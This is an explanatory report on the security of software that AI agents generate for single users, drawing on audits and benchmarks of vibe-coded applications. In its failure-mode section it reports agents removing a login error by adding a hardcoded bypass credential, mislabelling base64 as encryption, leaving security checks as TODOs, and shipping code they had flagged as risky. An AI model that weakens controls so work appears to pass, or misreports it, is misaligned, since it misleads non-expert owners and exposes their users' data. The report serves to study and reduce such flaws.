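# Assuring the security of per-user software generated by AI agents

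## What per-user generated software is and how it is made

Per-user software is a program, or a version of one, that AI agents generate for a single person or organisation. An AI agent here is a language model with tools that let it write files, run commands and try again when something breaks. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, calls such on-demand programs "instant software".

For most programs in use today, a vendor wrote one version, tested it and shipped identical files to everyone. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent* that this arrangement neglects unusual wishes. Their example is a user of ColorNote, a note-taking app, who kept deleting notes by accident and wanted a confirmation window. The vendor will build the window only if it outranks other requests, and then every user gets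 it, including those who don't want it.

The shared release has one large security advantage. If a million people run the same code, the vendor can afford to pay specialists to attack it, and one fix helps every user. If those people each run a different program instead, each program has a single owner and almost no budget for checking. Whether anyone still has good reason to trust such a program depends heavily on how it was made.

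### Three forms

The most familiar form is the app built from scratch on an app builder, a website where the user describes a program in a chat window and an agent writes it. Well-known builders include Lovable, Bolt and v0 (Acharya, 2026). The common name for working this way is vibe coding. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains that in strict vibe coding the user accepts the code without thorough review or manual testing and deals with any problem by typing another prompt.

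In the second form, a vendor's agent makes a variant of the vendor's product for each customer. A variant is one user's version of a product whose other users have different versions. Wang and colleagues, whose testing system Aladdin is meant for such apps, sketch how this would work. The customer sends a request to the vendor. An agent working inside the vendor's systems, with access to the source code, writes the change and compiles a separate app, which the vendor tests and delivers to that one customer. The vendor keeps the code secret and can refuse requests. A vendor could also use automated product optimisation, in which agents choose, build and release changes based on usage data instead of customer requests, with little or no human decision.

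Thirdly, an organisation can replace software it used to buy. Most business software is now sold as a subscription (software as a service, or SaaS), which means the vendor runs the program on its own servers and the customer pays monthly. An organisation that has an agent write a replacement saves the fee but takes over the vendor's maintenance work, including security fixes. Its security staff may not know about the replacement at first. *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin said two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use Lovable, often after employees found it themselves.

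Vendors, large companies and lone builders differ in who is available to check the software for security problems. A vendor has engineers and an existing set of tests, a large company has at least an IT department, and a lone builder has only the chat with the AI agent.

### How much of it there is

Most estimates of scale start with Lovable because it publishes figures. *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the company was approaching eight million users in November 2025, when its chief executive, Anton Osika, told a conference in Lisbon that users were building 100,000 new products a day. By November 2026 the rate was 1.2 million new projects a week, or roughly 170,000 a day, according to *How did Lovable grow so fast?* by Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C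 funding* (2026) put the total number of projects since the November 2024 launch at more than 60 million by August, and Sacra, an investment research firm, put it above 70 million by September.

A project is a long way from an app in daily use, though. Verna also reports more than a billion visits a month to Lovable-built apps, or about 14 for each of the 70 million projects. Lovable (2026) describes the median app it hosts as small and low-traffic. Many of these projects are also not per-user software in the strict sense. In a survey that The Next Web covered in June 2026, over half of the respondents said they were building a business, so presumably they hope to serve many customers with one shared release. The count also leaves out Lovable's competitors and every program that someone has a general coding agent write on a laptop, and there is no good figure for per-user software as such.

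Even the rough numbers rule out having human experts review every project. Spending ten minutes on each new Lovable project would take about 200,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 5,000 people, and that doesn't include reviewing later changes.

### One request, from chat window to running app

A hypothetical clinic has a few doctors, two receptionists and a manager, none of whom program. The manager is tired of patients booking by telephone, so he or she opens an app builder and asks for an app where patients can book, move and cancel appointments, and where reception can see the day's list. The generation pipeline is the chain of agents, models, tools, templates and libraries that turns this request into running software. The app counts as per-user software because the agent makes it for one clinic, even though hundreds of patients will use it.

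The request already contains a security decision, by omission. It lists features and leaves out who may see whose appointments, because to the manager that goes without saying. Almost everyone writes requests like this. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026), which is official guidance on the subject, offers a sample prompt for a team's task dashboard, with a weekly timeline and filters for each team member. It has nothing about who may open the dashboard. (The Centre does add that several rounds of prompting, review and testing may have to follow.)

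The request then passes through the agent harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and checks while it works. The model proposes a plan with a booking page, a reception page, sign-in by email, and a database of patients and appointments. Suppose the agent also adds a box to the booking form for the reason for the visit. The clinic's app would then hold health information, which makes any leak far more serious. The manager may have seen the box in the plan and thought it was a useful addition. The Canadian Centre warns that AI models are trained to agree with the user, so asking the agent whether the plan is secure may not help much. The Centre recommends neutral questions that don't suggest a preferred answer.

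Then the agent writes the code. When a patient cancels an appointment, the browser sends the appointment's number to the clinic's server, which deletes the booking. The code has to check that the appointment belongs to the person asking. The agent can put that check on the server, where users can't bypass it. If it instead only hides the cancel button on other patients' screens, anyone who knows how to send the message directly can cancel a stranger's appointment. The two versions look the same to a manager clicking through the app, and the agent chooses which one to write. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, by Koul (2026), who runs AI applications for marketing at the consultancy Thoughtworks, finds that agents tend towards the path of least resistance and often recommend insecure configurations.

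The agent writes only some of the code. For the calendar, the dates and the text-message reminders, it uses libraries, which are ready-made code by other people, and most of those depend on further libraries. Each time the agent adds a library, it decides to trust strangers with patients' data, in one line of a file that the manager never opens.

The database matters most, and app builders have made it very easy to set up. According to Sacra, Lovable has offered built-in hosting, databases, storage and sign-in since September 2025, so users have less to set up separately. But users who never set up a database never have to decide who may read which rows. The agent decides this in the access rules it writes, or the platform's engineers do in the defaults they choose. If those rules or defaults let any signed-in user read the whole appointments table, each patient still sees only their own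 bookings on the screen, but can download everyone else's with the browser's built-in developer tools.

The manager tries the app by booking a test appointment, gets the confirmation and publishes the app. Publishing is the only step that a person clearly approves, and the manager approves it because the app works. CQUniversity's *‘Vibe coding’ is fun and easy, but there’s a major catch* warns against treating generated software as ready for real use simply because it works.

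The app also keeps changing. In spring the manager asks for a way to upload referral letters. The agent adds file storage, which needs its own access rules, and may rewrite the cancellation code along the way. CQUniversity describes the common experience of asking for one fix and discovering a new fault somewhere else. Any checks made in winter tested an earlier version of the app. Lovable's users can copy their code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, and hand it over to engineers as the app grows, but the clinic has no engineers.

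The clinic's manager makes two choices, to request the software and to publish it, and sees neither as a security decision. The agent and the platform's defaults determine everything in between. In its guidance, the Canadian Centre holds the user responsible for directing the work and validating the results, but also says that secure, production-ready code still requires technical expertise, which the manager lacks.

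### Words for what can go wrong

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone read, change or block what they should not be able to. The clinic's app could have all three kinds. The open appointments table lets a patient read other people's visits, and the missing check on cancellation lets a stranger change them. If one visitor can reserve every slot for a month, they can block everyone else.

Assurance means justified confidence that a program will behave acceptably where it is actually used. After the pretend booking the manager is confident, but that confidence is only weakly justified because it rests on a single test by one honest user.

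A program's evaluator is whatever accepts or rejects it before release. It can be a human reviewer, a suite of automatic tests, or a proof checker, which is software that verifies a mathematical argument about the program. The clinic's evaluator is the manager with ten minutes to spare. A false acceptance occurs when a program passes its evaluator but would behave unacceptably in use, such as when an app with an open appointments table passes the pretend booking.

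Some false acceptances happen because the evaluator checks carefully against the wrong requirements. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people concerned want and what the written requirements include. The clinic's patients, who have the most to lose, never saw the manager's request. They want their visits hidden from one another, but the request omits this, so an app that showed every booking to everyone would satisfy it.

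The model gap is the difference between the conditions someone assumes when checking a program and the conditions in which it is used. ("Model" here means a simplified picture of the world, not a language model.) Suppose whoever writes the tests assumes that each account belongs to one person. At the clinic, both receptionists share a login on a front-desk computer that stays signed in over lunch, while patients wait a metre away. The code may pass every test and still leave the day's list open to anyone in the waiting room. More tests of the same kind would not have found this problem, because finding it required someone to visit the front desk.

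### "Bespoke enough": the NCSC's forecast and its verdict

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, addressed the third form, replacement of bought software, in March 2026, after a fall in software shares. In February, a Substack article by Citrini Research had argued that customers would soon create their own business systems by prompting AI, and the shares of SaaS companies lost nearly a trillion dollars within days, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, responded on 24 March with a blog post, *Vibe check: AI may replace SaaS (but not for a while)*. The post called the crash "a billion-dollar wobble", although INSEAD Knowledge's figure is almost a thousand times larger.

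Chismon's argument is mainly about cost. Companies took to SaaS because it was cheaper and easier than running their own programs. If agents make it cheap to build something "bespoke enough" in-house, the same motive gives companies an incentive to leave it. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports his evidence, which was anecdotes of developers who rebuilt a subscription product in hours, often after a price rise or a restriction on features. He expected the shift to take several years and to depend on how complex a system is and how much risk its owner tolerates. He could imagine vendors surviving if their service had become critical to a business, met regulatory requirements, or held a critical mass of data across customers. By those criteria, the clinic might well drop its booking subscription but would be much slower to drop the system that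 holds its medical records.

Anecdotes about building a first version in hours are weak evidence of what it costs to keep the software running for five years. INSEAD Knowledge raises the related objection that the investors' thesis assumes a frictionless world. Chismon's slower timetable avoids most of that objection.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* reports his view that vibe coding posed an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at the time. According to The Record, this is because generated code can be unreliable, hard to maintain and prone to security flaws, and the people deploying it may tolerate too much.

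The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, speaking in San Francisco the same day, also criticised manually produced software, calling it "consistently vulnerable". ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites NCSC research in which defects per line of code stay broadly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. If both trends hold, the number of defects also doubles every 42 months. Agents that write more code at the same defect rate would speed up that growth. They improve matters only if they lower the defect rate or if somebody finds and repairs the flaws faster.

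Chismon suggested that, with enough safeguards, generated code might end up more locked down than the best SaaS product. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists the safeguards he proposed, including tools that write secure code by default and proof of where a model came from. He also wanted all code to be reviewed by AI. This is the job of a reviewing agent, an AI agent that inspects code for flaws whether or not it also wrote the code. Finally, he wanted fixed rules and protected hosting that restrict what a program can do even after an attacker has taken it over. This is containment, which means limits enforced from outside a program on what data, networks and functions it can reach. He admitted that no one yet knows exactly which measures would make a future with generated code safer.

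The verdict dates from March, and models have since become much stronger, which helps attackers as well as builders. In December NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The Canadian Centre's guidance from October is more useful for deciding about a particular app. It places vibe coding on a spectrum of risk and recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. Prototypes and internal tools that touch no sensitive data are at the low end, and code that handles sign-in, secrets or personal information is much higher up. The clinic's app belongs in the higher-risk group because it signs patients in and stores each patient's reason for seeing a doctor.

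## How security flaws get into generated applications

The clinic's app is hypothetical, but people have made thousands of real programs the same way, and the code for many is public on GitHub. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 of them and audited 200 that were live on the internet. They traced each confirmed flaw through the project's history to find out how it was introduced.

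### How the researchers chose and audited the applications

GitHub doesn't label projects as vibe-coded, so the researchers searched for traces that two popular agents leave. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its settings in a folder with a recognisable name, and Lovable lists itself as the author in a web page's hidden description. The search returned 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed tutorials, poorly documented projects and very small or very large ones.

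The researchers then checked who had written each project. Programmers save sets of changes as commits, and agents usually sign theirs. An application qualified only if an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. The first-commit rule excludes older programs that people had written before bringing in an agent. They chose 90% because projects below that level still contained a fair amount of human-written logic, while a stricter threshold would have excluded projects where a person had only edited the documentation.

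Of the 9,041 applications that passed, 96% are web applications. The median application has 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, with only about eight days between its first and last commits. Of the web applications, 984 were live, and the researchers drew their sample of 200 at random from those.

AI agents first audited each application and produced four reports on it. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then looked for a path by which an attacker's input could reach the faulty code, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This reduced the candidates to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined each one, and they confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable as vulnerabilities. A blind check by two outside experts suggested that the audit had missed few.

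### What the audit found

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated severity using the method of OWASP, a foundation that publishes web security guidance. They rated 65.77% of the flaws Critical or High, the top two grades, and 9.36% in the lowest grade.

Three categories account for 60% of the flaws. The largest, broken access control, lets people reach data or functions they have no right to. It makes up 28.58% of the flaws and affects 64% of the applications. The clinic's missing check on cancellations would be an example. About three-quarters of these flaws are in server code, which users never see.

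Injection makes up 16.78% of the flaws and affects 54% of the applications. A program with an injection flaw treats text from a user as an instruction. Suppose the clinic's app looks up patients with a database command that includes whatever the receptionist types. Someone who types database code instead of a name can make the database run it, and perhaps list every patient.

Authentication failures (14.84% of the flaws, 51.5% of the applications) are faults in how a program establishes who someone is, such as a login that accepts a wrong password or a session that anyone can take over.

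Per-user software tends to be small, and the smaller audited applications had more vulnerabilities per line of code. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 for those above 20,000 lines. This may be because even a tiny app needs a login, a database and access rules, so the risky parts take up more of the code. The auditors may also have overlooked more in the large applications. The small group contains only 15 applications, so its figure is rough, though the density also falls steadily across the two groups in between. Small applications have fewer flaws in total, averaging 2.13 against 12.38 for the largest, but an attacker may need only one.

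It's unclear how well the sample represents per-user software. Someone like the clinic's manager would probably never put the code on GitHub, and the researchers' filters removed projects with fewer than 500 lines or ten commits, which excludes the smallest personal tools. The study covers only two agents, although the main results held when the researchers analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately. It does not cover phone apps or desktop programs.

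### Eight ways a flaw gets in

Two of the researchers read the faulty code, its history and any surrounding comments, and described in their own words how each flaw had arisen. They merged their descriptions into eight failure modes in three classes. Memory defects arise when an agent loses track of a security task, objective defects when it puts a working program ahead of a safe one, and knowledge defects when the agent or the user fails to recognise what security requires.

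| Class | Failure mode | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Rated Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
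| Knowledge | Hallucination | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

One memory defect is incomplete change propagation, in which an agent adds a protection in one place but leaves it out in others. In one of the audited applications, the agent added a group of new routes (web server addresses that each accept one kind of request) under `/api/v1` and wrote a function that rejects any request without a valid key. It attached this function only to the new routes. Eleven older routes, including one for transcribing audio, stayed open to anyone who knew their addresses.

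A person who reviewed only that change would see a correct key check and probably approve it. To notice the flaw, they would have to list every route in the program and find the ones without the check. Similarly, when the agent adds referral letters for the clinic in spring, it might write a careful ownership check for the letters but leave the cancellation route from winter without one. The reverse also happens, when an agent adds a new route without the check that every existing route has.

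Forgotten obligations are security tasks that an agent puts off and never finishes. In another application, the sign-in code looked up a user by email address, but the agent had left a TODO comment in place of the password check, to be added once the database had a password field. The comment ended, "For now, just log them in." The application went live without the check, so anyone could get into a registered user's account by entering that user's email address and any password.

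The owner could easily have missed this fault, because people test a login by typing the right password, and only entering a wrong one would have exposed it. These flaws are few but nearly always serious. They should also be among the easiest to catch, since the agent often leaves a written note where the flaw is, and a simple text search for these notes before release would find many of the flaws.

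One objective defect is demo-oriented design, in which an agent builds something good enough to show and the owner then puts it into real use. One application stored its users' access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, in the browser after passing them through a function named "encrypt". The function only converted them to base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A comment in the code described this as being for a demo.

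Function-fix side effects occur when a user reports an error and the agent removes it by weakening the control that caused it. When one application's login service kept failing, the agent added a second login method that bypassed the service and used a hardcoded username and password. To the user, the bug was gone. A non-programmer who can only report what is broken on the screen would have difficulty telling this kind of repair from a proper one.

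**Knowledge defects.** More than half of the flaws break what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which a safe program has to follow but the user's request doesn't mention. For example, the program must scramble passwords before storing them, and the server must check permissions itself.

In the researchers' example, a web page inserts a response from an outside service directly into its own content. If the response contains code, the visitor's browser runs it as though the site's owner had put it there. This is cross-site scripting, a form of injection. The remedy is escaping, which replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as text but doesn't execute. The agent had left that step out. At the clinic, a hostile patient could type code into the "reason for visit" box. When a receptionist opened the day's list, the code would run in their browser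 with their access to everyone's appointments.

No ordinary user would think to ask for escaping, and the page looks the same without it as long as everyone types ordinary text. This is another case of the requirement gap. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, gives an example close to the clinic's referral letters, in which ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) wrote code that lets visitors upload files to a website. The code works, but a visitor can save files outside the intended folder, overwrite other files and upload malicious programs. The paper attributes such omissions partly to training data, since models learn from public code that nobody selected for security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study with professional engineers, likewise found that coding assistants leave out security constraints unless someone explicitly asks for them.

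The 55.5% is less certain than the count of flaws. The researchers could see a user's instructions only where the project had preserved them, so they usually had to infer that nobody had stated the rule. Some of these flaws may instead come from bad instructions. The label "knowledge" may also be misleading, because when the researchers later replayed some of the tasks, agents sometimes pointed out a risk and shipped the insecure code anyway. But the category is almost four times as large as the next one, so moderate sorting errors wouldn't change their order.

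User-dependent security covers steps that the agent leaves to a user who may not know about them. One application exported backups of its database and apparently relied on the user to keep them out of the published code. The user uploaded the backups, which contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, to a public GitHub page.

In the few cases of hallucination, the agent relied on something that doesn't exist. One program called an encryption function that its library had never contained. The call failed, but the program's error handling hid the failure, so the program kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Most invented functions cause visible errors and are fixed before release, so they aren't counted. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) describes a related danger with whole packages of code. Models tend to invent the same plausible package names repeatedly,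 so an attacker can publish malware under one of those names and wait for an agent to install it.

Finally, the user can ask for something unsafe. One project included instructions to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount and is easy to break, and the agent followed them. The researchers found only nine such cases, but again they could count only instructions that remained in the project.

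### Comparisons with human-written code

Human programmers also write insecure web applications, and the audit had no matched group of human-written applications to compare with the 91%. Deng and colleagues warn against directly comparing their results with OWASP's industry figures, because the two cover different kinds of applications and use different detection methods. They found broken access control in 64% of applications, while OWASP reports it in 3.74%. Four AI reports per application, followed by human checks, will find more flaws than a lighter test would.

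Other studies comparing the security of AI-written and human-written code have produced conflicting results. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to inconsistent methods. People and models often get different tasks or instructions, and studies measure security differently.

The study closest to per-user software is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected almost 18,000 working sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to let a tool record them, along with who wrote each line. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that compares code with patterns of known mistakes, before and after every commit. Commits introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines when an agent had written more than 99% of the code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people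 wrote everything.

That makes the agents' code almost four times worse, but the comparison isn't like for like, because developers chose which tasks to hand over. The human rate may also look better than it is. The overall rate is 0.13, which seems possible only if vibe coding produced a few per cent of all the lines, although it accounts for 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must then be very large, and if some are bulk additions, such as copied libraries, they could be skewing the human rate.

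Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, kept the task more constant by giving three AI models short descriptions of human-written functions from public projects and having them write their own versions. They compared 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions. In Java, Semgrep flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the AI ones, depending on the model. The gap was smaller in Python, at 5.6% for the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% for the AI ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity findings than any model's code, mostly because of buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data.

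*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier version of the same research, covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI code has more high-severity vulnerabilities. Egli and Balebako object that the models in it worked from a description and an outline of the function, which is arguably a different task from the one the human programmers had. The newer study's choice of languages also limits what it can show about web applications, which mostly use JavaScript and TypeScript, and its three model families are fairly old by now. In a small later test, code from Claude Opus 4.8 still had security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, but the researchers had drawn those tasks from a set chosen for being prone to problems.

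Agents look better in established projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched pull requests in popular GitHub projects for patterns that suggest a security mistake. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and accept or refuse. The patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its requests were about eight times as long as the others', so each had more room for a mistake.

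*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code whose comments credited an AI tool with matched, older human code from the same projects. The CodeQL scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code, but many of those alerts only concern unused code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

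The absolute numbers are not comparable across studies. Human code has 0.12 findings per 1,000 lines in Baumann and colleagues' data and 13.56 in Mao and colleagues', more than a hundred times as many. The unit of counting matters as much. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of 7,703 files that programmers had attributed to AI tools. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' 91%, because if 12% of files have a weakness, an application with 100 files will have about a dozen weak ones.

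Differences in who decides what the agent writes and who checks it probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, AI mostly writes tests, documentation and the code that connects other parts, while people write most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Where human review was shallow, flaws from AI lasted longer and spread to more files. An agent in such a project gets safer work and someone reviews it, whereas the clinic's agent also writes the login and access rules, which nobody reads.

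For that reason, the reassuring results from popular projects don't carry over to most per-user software. Neither do the results of two studies of ordinary bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found agents' pull requests slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undo Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. But developers undo changes that cause trouble they can see, and a missing access check may cause no visible trouble until someone exploits it. More relevant results from Baumann and colleagues and from Improta and colleagues suggest that unreviewed AI code has more security flaws than human code in languages other than C, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many more.

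The skill of the person giving the instructions also matters. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, most of them freelancers, build a small web application with a registration page, a login and a list of links. Some worked without AI, and others used the free or paid version of Google's Gemini. Security didn't differ significantly between the groups, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small difference. Developers with more programming experience wrote safer code, and Gemini didn't make up for a lack of it. Unlike the clinic's manager, all the participants could program and had been told to pay attention to security.

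## How far instructions, training and stronger models reduce the flaws

An app builder can change the model, the agent harness and the instructions that accompany every request, even when the user, like the clinic's manager, can't program. If those changes removed nearly all flaws, it would matter much less that nobody reads the code. They already remove a good share of them, and in one experiment adding a few words to the request reduced flaws more than using a stronger model did.

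### Six agents and 150 known vulnerabilities

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often agents write secure code when nobody mentions security. It uses 150 vulnerabilities in real software, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts built from flaws in their own companies' code. For each vulnerability, the researchers deleted the faulty code and had agents rewrite it from a description. They made three tasks per vulnerability, 450 in all, by deleting only the function with the flaw, the whole file, or a large part of the project.

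The descriptions cover what the code must do and leave out security. An AI agent drafted them without access to the repair, and experts then removed any wording that revealed the repair or pushed towards the old flaw. Hidden functional tests check whether each answer works, and hidden security tests attack the running program. As a control, the researchers pasted the repair into the flawed code as comments, which don't affect how the code runs, and dropped any vulnerability for which this code passed the security tests.

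The six agents passed the functional tests on between 73.6% and 91.3% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, writing code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score but the lowest combined score (16.4%), so an agent that is very good at writing working programs can still be bad at making them secure. Taking more steps doesn't seem to help. Fable 5 used the fewest steps per task, and for most models the secure answers took about as many steps as the vulnerable ones.

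In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a mistake in how the program handled damaged archives, but none of the checks used a hostile file. Kimi-K3 had chosen a settings reader that creates any object named in the file, so an attacker's upload could write files to the server. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe version of the same reader and passed.

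The 25.1% is unreliable as an estimate of how much generated code is secure. It could be too low because Wu and colleagues chose places where earlier programmers had already introduced vulnerabilities, and preferred difficult cases among the public ones. But a pass means only that one particular vulnerability is absent, so code that passed may still be insecure. Some agents also seem to have reproduced the original public code from memory, including its flaw. That should happen less often with the clinic's app, which has no well-known original.

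The agents did best where protection is part of careful coding, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading its first item. Across all six agents, 34.3% of answers to memory-safety tasks were functional and secure, compared with 18.3% for access control. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to fetch something for them, and 0.7% for information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold.

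In one of the forgery tasks, the code had to fetch a file from a user-supplied address. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server. One check that the file is in a permitted folder would fix this, but the description didn't specify which files were off limits. The clinic's most important rules also have to be specified, because an agent can't infer from careful coding which parts of a patient's record the booking page may send to the browser.

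The results are mildly encouraging for programs written from scratch. When the agents had to write more of the project, they produced working code less often, but the combined score stayed roughly level for most of them and rose for some. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 20.0% on single functions to 30.7% on the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent completing existing code tends to follow the old design, while an agent that builds the whole module can choose a safer one.

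### Newer models on an older test

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found a similar gap with SusVibes, a benchmark first released in December 2025. Its 186 tasks come from open-source Python projects, and each asks for a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-Agent harness, did best on the functional tests, with working code for 57.0% of the tasks. Its code both worked and was secure for 11.8% of all tasks.

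In one task it rewrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The code returned the correct result, but it did so immediately for accounts without a usable password, where the safe version is designed to take as long as a normal check. An attacker could measure the difference to find out which usernames exist. A functional test would be unlikely to catch this, since it checks the result and not the timing.

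Endor Labs, a software security company, keeps testing new models on SusVibes tasks. Its prompts ask the agent to follow security best practice, which gives the agent more help than Wu and colleagues' task descriptions, which don't mention security. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports the company's September results for three Anthropic models. These results and the company's earlier scores form a series in which every model ran in the same harness, Claude Code.

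| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The first three models got better at writing working code but not noticeably better at making it secure. The later ones improved at both, so stronger models help. However, the last step in the table brought more working code without raising the secure share. OpenAI's models made a similar jump, from a combined score of 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% with GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). Models released since September may do better still.

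Part of any such score can come from memory, because the repairs for these old flaws are public and may be in a model's training data. Endor Labs therefore removes answers it judges to be recalled or copied. Before the removal, Opus 5 had scored 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1's 41.3%. The company also found during the year that its earlier checks had missed some cheating, so the older rows are less certain than the newer ones. Nobody has published a repair for the clinic's app, so the lower scores after the removal are more relevant to software like it.

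The model can also notice security problems that no one asked it to look for. In a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, the agent had to make an error log available over the network. The original programmers had served the log in a way that skipped the login check. Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code first, worked out that serving the log this way would bypass the check, and built a route that required a login. No other combination of model and harness on the company's leaderboard had solved that task securely.

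The harness also affects the score. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), Fable 5 scored 29% in the Cursor harness, about ten points more than in Claude Code, where timeouts and recalled answers had lowered its score. Even the best of these results leaves more than half of the working code vulnerable, and the owner can't tell which code that is. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, argues that someone has to read every patch to find the secure ones. This argument holds even though Endor Labs makes money from security checks.

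### What a few extra words can do

Wu and colleagues also reran four of their six agents with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The combined score of GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Functional scores hardly changed. These models can evidently write more secure code than they do when nobody asks for it. But scores for information exposure and request forgery remained among the lowest, presumably because a general reminder doesn't specify which data to withhold.

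Zhao and colleagues had less success with the older Claude 4 Sonnet. Their standard prompt already contained a general reminder. When they also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the combined score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the functional score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. They also tried having the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it started. It picked about seven per task, although usually only one was correct, and often missed that one. The combined score was 14.5%, and the functional score fell to 50.0%.

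Deng and colleagues tested whether prompts, models and a harness could prevent flaws they had found when auditing vibe-coded applications. They randomly chose 70 vulnerabilities from those they could reconstruct, covering all eight of their failure modes except hallucination. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. They ran each test three times under each of eight configurations, for 1,680 runs in total.

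The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, with an ordinary harness and a short request of the kind a non-expert would write. Each of the other configurations differed from the baseline in one way.

| Configuration | What changed | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|---|
| Production-ready prompt | The request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Hardened harness | The harness includes written security guidance | 11.9% |
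| Polished prompt | The request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Self-check prompt | The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Baseline | Nothing | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| Professional prompt | The request has detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The stronger model appears to do worse by only one run out of 210, so the comparison shows only that it brought no visible gain. The polished and self-check prompts differ from the baseline by only a few runs. The production-ready prompt and the hardened harness both cut the flaws by more than half, and an app builder could add either to every project without the user noticing.

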